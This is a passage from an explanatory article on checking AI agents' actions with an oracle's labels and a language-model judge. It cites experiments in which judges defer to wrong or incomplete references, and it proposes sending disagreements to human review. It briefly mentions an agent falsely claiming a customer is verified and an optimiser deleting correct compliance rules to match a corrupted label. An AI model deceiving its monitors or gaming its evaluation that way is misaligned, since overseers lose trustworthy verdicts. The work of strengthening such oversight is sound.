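| 10% | 10% | 180 | 50% | 100 | 10 |
| 20% | 10% | 260 | 31% | 200 | 20 |

The labels in the prompt came from a simulator, so the first row is the best match and the rule made sense. Copying the prompt and filling it with labels from a language model would be a mistake, because about 22% of such labels were wrong in the truck puzzle. A judge with an error rate of 10% would therefore be right in most disagreements with them.

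The 92% is an average over both kinds of disagreement, and the oracle's accuracy can differ greatly between them. Suppose 95% of customers are verified and the error rates are again 1% for the oracle and 10% for the judge. When the two disagree, the oracle is right 99.5% of the time if it reports "verified" but only 37% of the time if it reports "not verified". Unverified customers are so rare that even a good oracle is often wrong when it reports one and a fairly reliable judge disagrees.

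These calculations don't hold if the errors are related. If the oracle and the judge both treat the agent's false statement that the customer is verified as true, comparing their labels won't reveal the mistake. A judge that repeats the oracle's labels can't help find errors either, because it never disagrees with the oracle.

### What judges do with wrong references

Experiments with deliberately wrong references show that judges don't reliably follow, ignore or report them. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen language models as judges of answers to factual questions. Each judge had a reference answer and was required to accept answers that matched it. The researchers replaced the correct reference with a wrong one, either a random answer of the same type or a plausible mistake, and tested whether the judges still accepted a matching answer.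 In one example, the reference and the answer both named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*.

The table shows how often three of the judges accepted an answer that matched the wrong reference, for one set of general-knowledge questions.

| Judge | Random wrong reference | Plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 80.7% |
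| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 99.6% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to the judges' reliance on their own knowledge. The failures almost disappeared when the wrong reference matched the judge's own mistaken belief. But with a random wrong reference, GPT-4o also rejected the factually correct answer 91.7% of the time. It often rejected both that answer and the one matching the reference, so it wasn't simply grading by its own knowledge. By contrast, on science questions Qwen 2.5 72B accepted the factually correct answer, against the reference, 77% of the time.

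They conclude that even strong judges are vulnerable and that larger models are no better. The first claim is too broad, since GPT-5's overall accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 percentage points when the reference was wrong. Models that reason before answering also did much better than similar models that don't. For Qwen3 30B, accuracy on the general-knowledge questions with random references fell by 28.9 points without reasoning and 7.2 with it.

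Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference, an instruction close to the rule in the oracle prompt, reduced its accuracy drop on these questions from 37.3 to 22.5 points. Asking it to reason step by step helped with plausible references but increased the drop with random ones on three of the four question sets. In each of 50 cases where this reasoning turned a right verdict into a wrong one, its explanation cited facts that contradicted the reference.

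These results measure how consistently the judges followed the reference, and the judges could answer only "correct" or "incorrect". GPT-5's near-perfect score means that it would also have accepted almost every false reference without a warning. That is useful if the oracle is right, but dangerous if the evaluator hopes the judge will catch the oracle's errors.

#### A trusted record with gaps

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested a situation closer to a state oracle with missing labels. Judges had to decide whether an answer cited an outdated technical standard. They were given the titles, dates and summaries of the older and newer standards, and in most conditions also a line from a record showing whether the older one was still in force. The 48 outdated standards came from the official index of internet standards.

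With the correct record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, but a lookup in the record would have caught all of them. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated standards as "in force". The table shows how many of these 24 each judge caught. The last column comes from a separate run in which judges could also report that the record conflicted with the evidence.

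| Judge | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning | Conflicts reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. In 75 of the 77 misses, the judge passed the answer without comment. Replacing "in force" with "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't restore the lost catches. So a labeller can mislead a judge by leaving something out, even if everything it reports is correct.

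A warning that the record might be incomplete restored most of the catches for three judges, but also their false alarms. For example, GPT-5.5 wrongly judged that 8 of 48 current standards had been replaced when it had no record. It made no such mistakes with the incomplete record, but made 8 again when the warning was added. The record was correct about all 48. Shah and colleagues therefore think the warning made the judges rely on the texts again instead of weighing them against the record.

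The judges again caught fewer errors with a second random choice of deletions, though half of the 24 gaps were the same as before. The experiment covers one collection of documents and one kind of error, and the results for reported conflicts are exploratory. Unlike the oracle prompt, the prompt in this experiment didn't forbid the judges to contradict the record, so a stricter instruction might have led them to catch even fewer errors.

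*Trusting the Tool* (2026) had language models look for security flaws in code and gave them some false findings from an analysis program. In their written answers, the models disputed false alarms far more often than false claims that the code was safe. This suggests that a judge is more likely to question an oracle when it wrongly reports a violation than when it misses one.

### Deference or review?

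Under strict deference, the same labels always lead to the same facts, and a judge can't replace a good label with a bad guess. The correct record also removed false alarms about current standards for three of the four judges. But strict deference leaves every error in the oracle uncorrected, and a system that learns from the verdicts can make the damage worse. In one of Wahi's cases, a corrupted ground-truth label led an optimiser to delete correct compliance rules from a prompt so that its answers would agree with the label.

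An evaluator can keep most of the advantages of both approaches by basing the official verdict on the oracle's labels and using a judge to look for errors in them. The judge labels the same propositions without seeing the oracle's labels. A program then compares the two sets and sends any disagreements to a person, so the judge can flag a label for checking but can't change a verdict by itself.

The judge should answer before it sees the oracle's labels. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that seven of eight judges gave lower scores when the prompt included information about an earlier evaluation, and recommends leaving such information out where possible. In *Trusting the Tool*, instructions didn't reliably stop models from deferring to false findings. A separate call that checked each finding against the code worked better, raising accuracy by 12 percentage points on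 300 new pairs of code samples when models were given false assurances, without lowering it when the findings were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

The judge's independent answer shouldn't become the new ground truth. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had judges answer each question themselves and then use their answer as the reference. This helped when the judge's answer was right, but when it was wrong, the judge penalised correct answers.

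Reviewing every disagreement may take too much time. In the first row of the earlier table, a reviewer would settle 108 disagreements per 1,000 labels to find 9 oracle errors. The evaluator can narrow the review by focusing on cases where the oracle reports "not verified" and the judge disagrees. If 95% of customers are verified, these are only about 14 of the 108 disagreements, but they contain about 95% of the errors that a full review would find. The few remaining errors are wrong reports of "verified", which can hide an unauthorised refund, so the evaluator should still review a sample of the other disagreements. Reviewing a sample of agreements is also necessary, because it's the only way to find errors that the oracle and the judge share.

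A reviewer should overrule the oracle only on more direct evidence than the label. For the label *verified*, this could be the identity service's record of the check. A judge's confident explanation isn't enough, since it may rest on the same misleading conversation. If the label was wrong, the evaluator should correct it, run the monitor again from that step, and look for the same fault in other traces. Keeping the original label beside the correction lets others see how often the oracle has been overruled and why.

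Wahi lets a mechanical check overrule a language model's approval, but never lets a language model overrule a mechanical rejection. This suits his system, where a wrong rejection only discards a proposed change to a prompt. In an audit, a wrong rejection is a false accusation against the agent, so a person should be able to overrule rejections too.

There may be no time for a review before a running agent acts, so the evaluator needs a default that depends on how serious a mistake would be. If the labels disagree about *verified* just before a 60-dollar refund, the system can hold the payment until someone has checked. If they disagree about whether the agent has looked up the order, the system can let the agent continue and record the disagreement for later.
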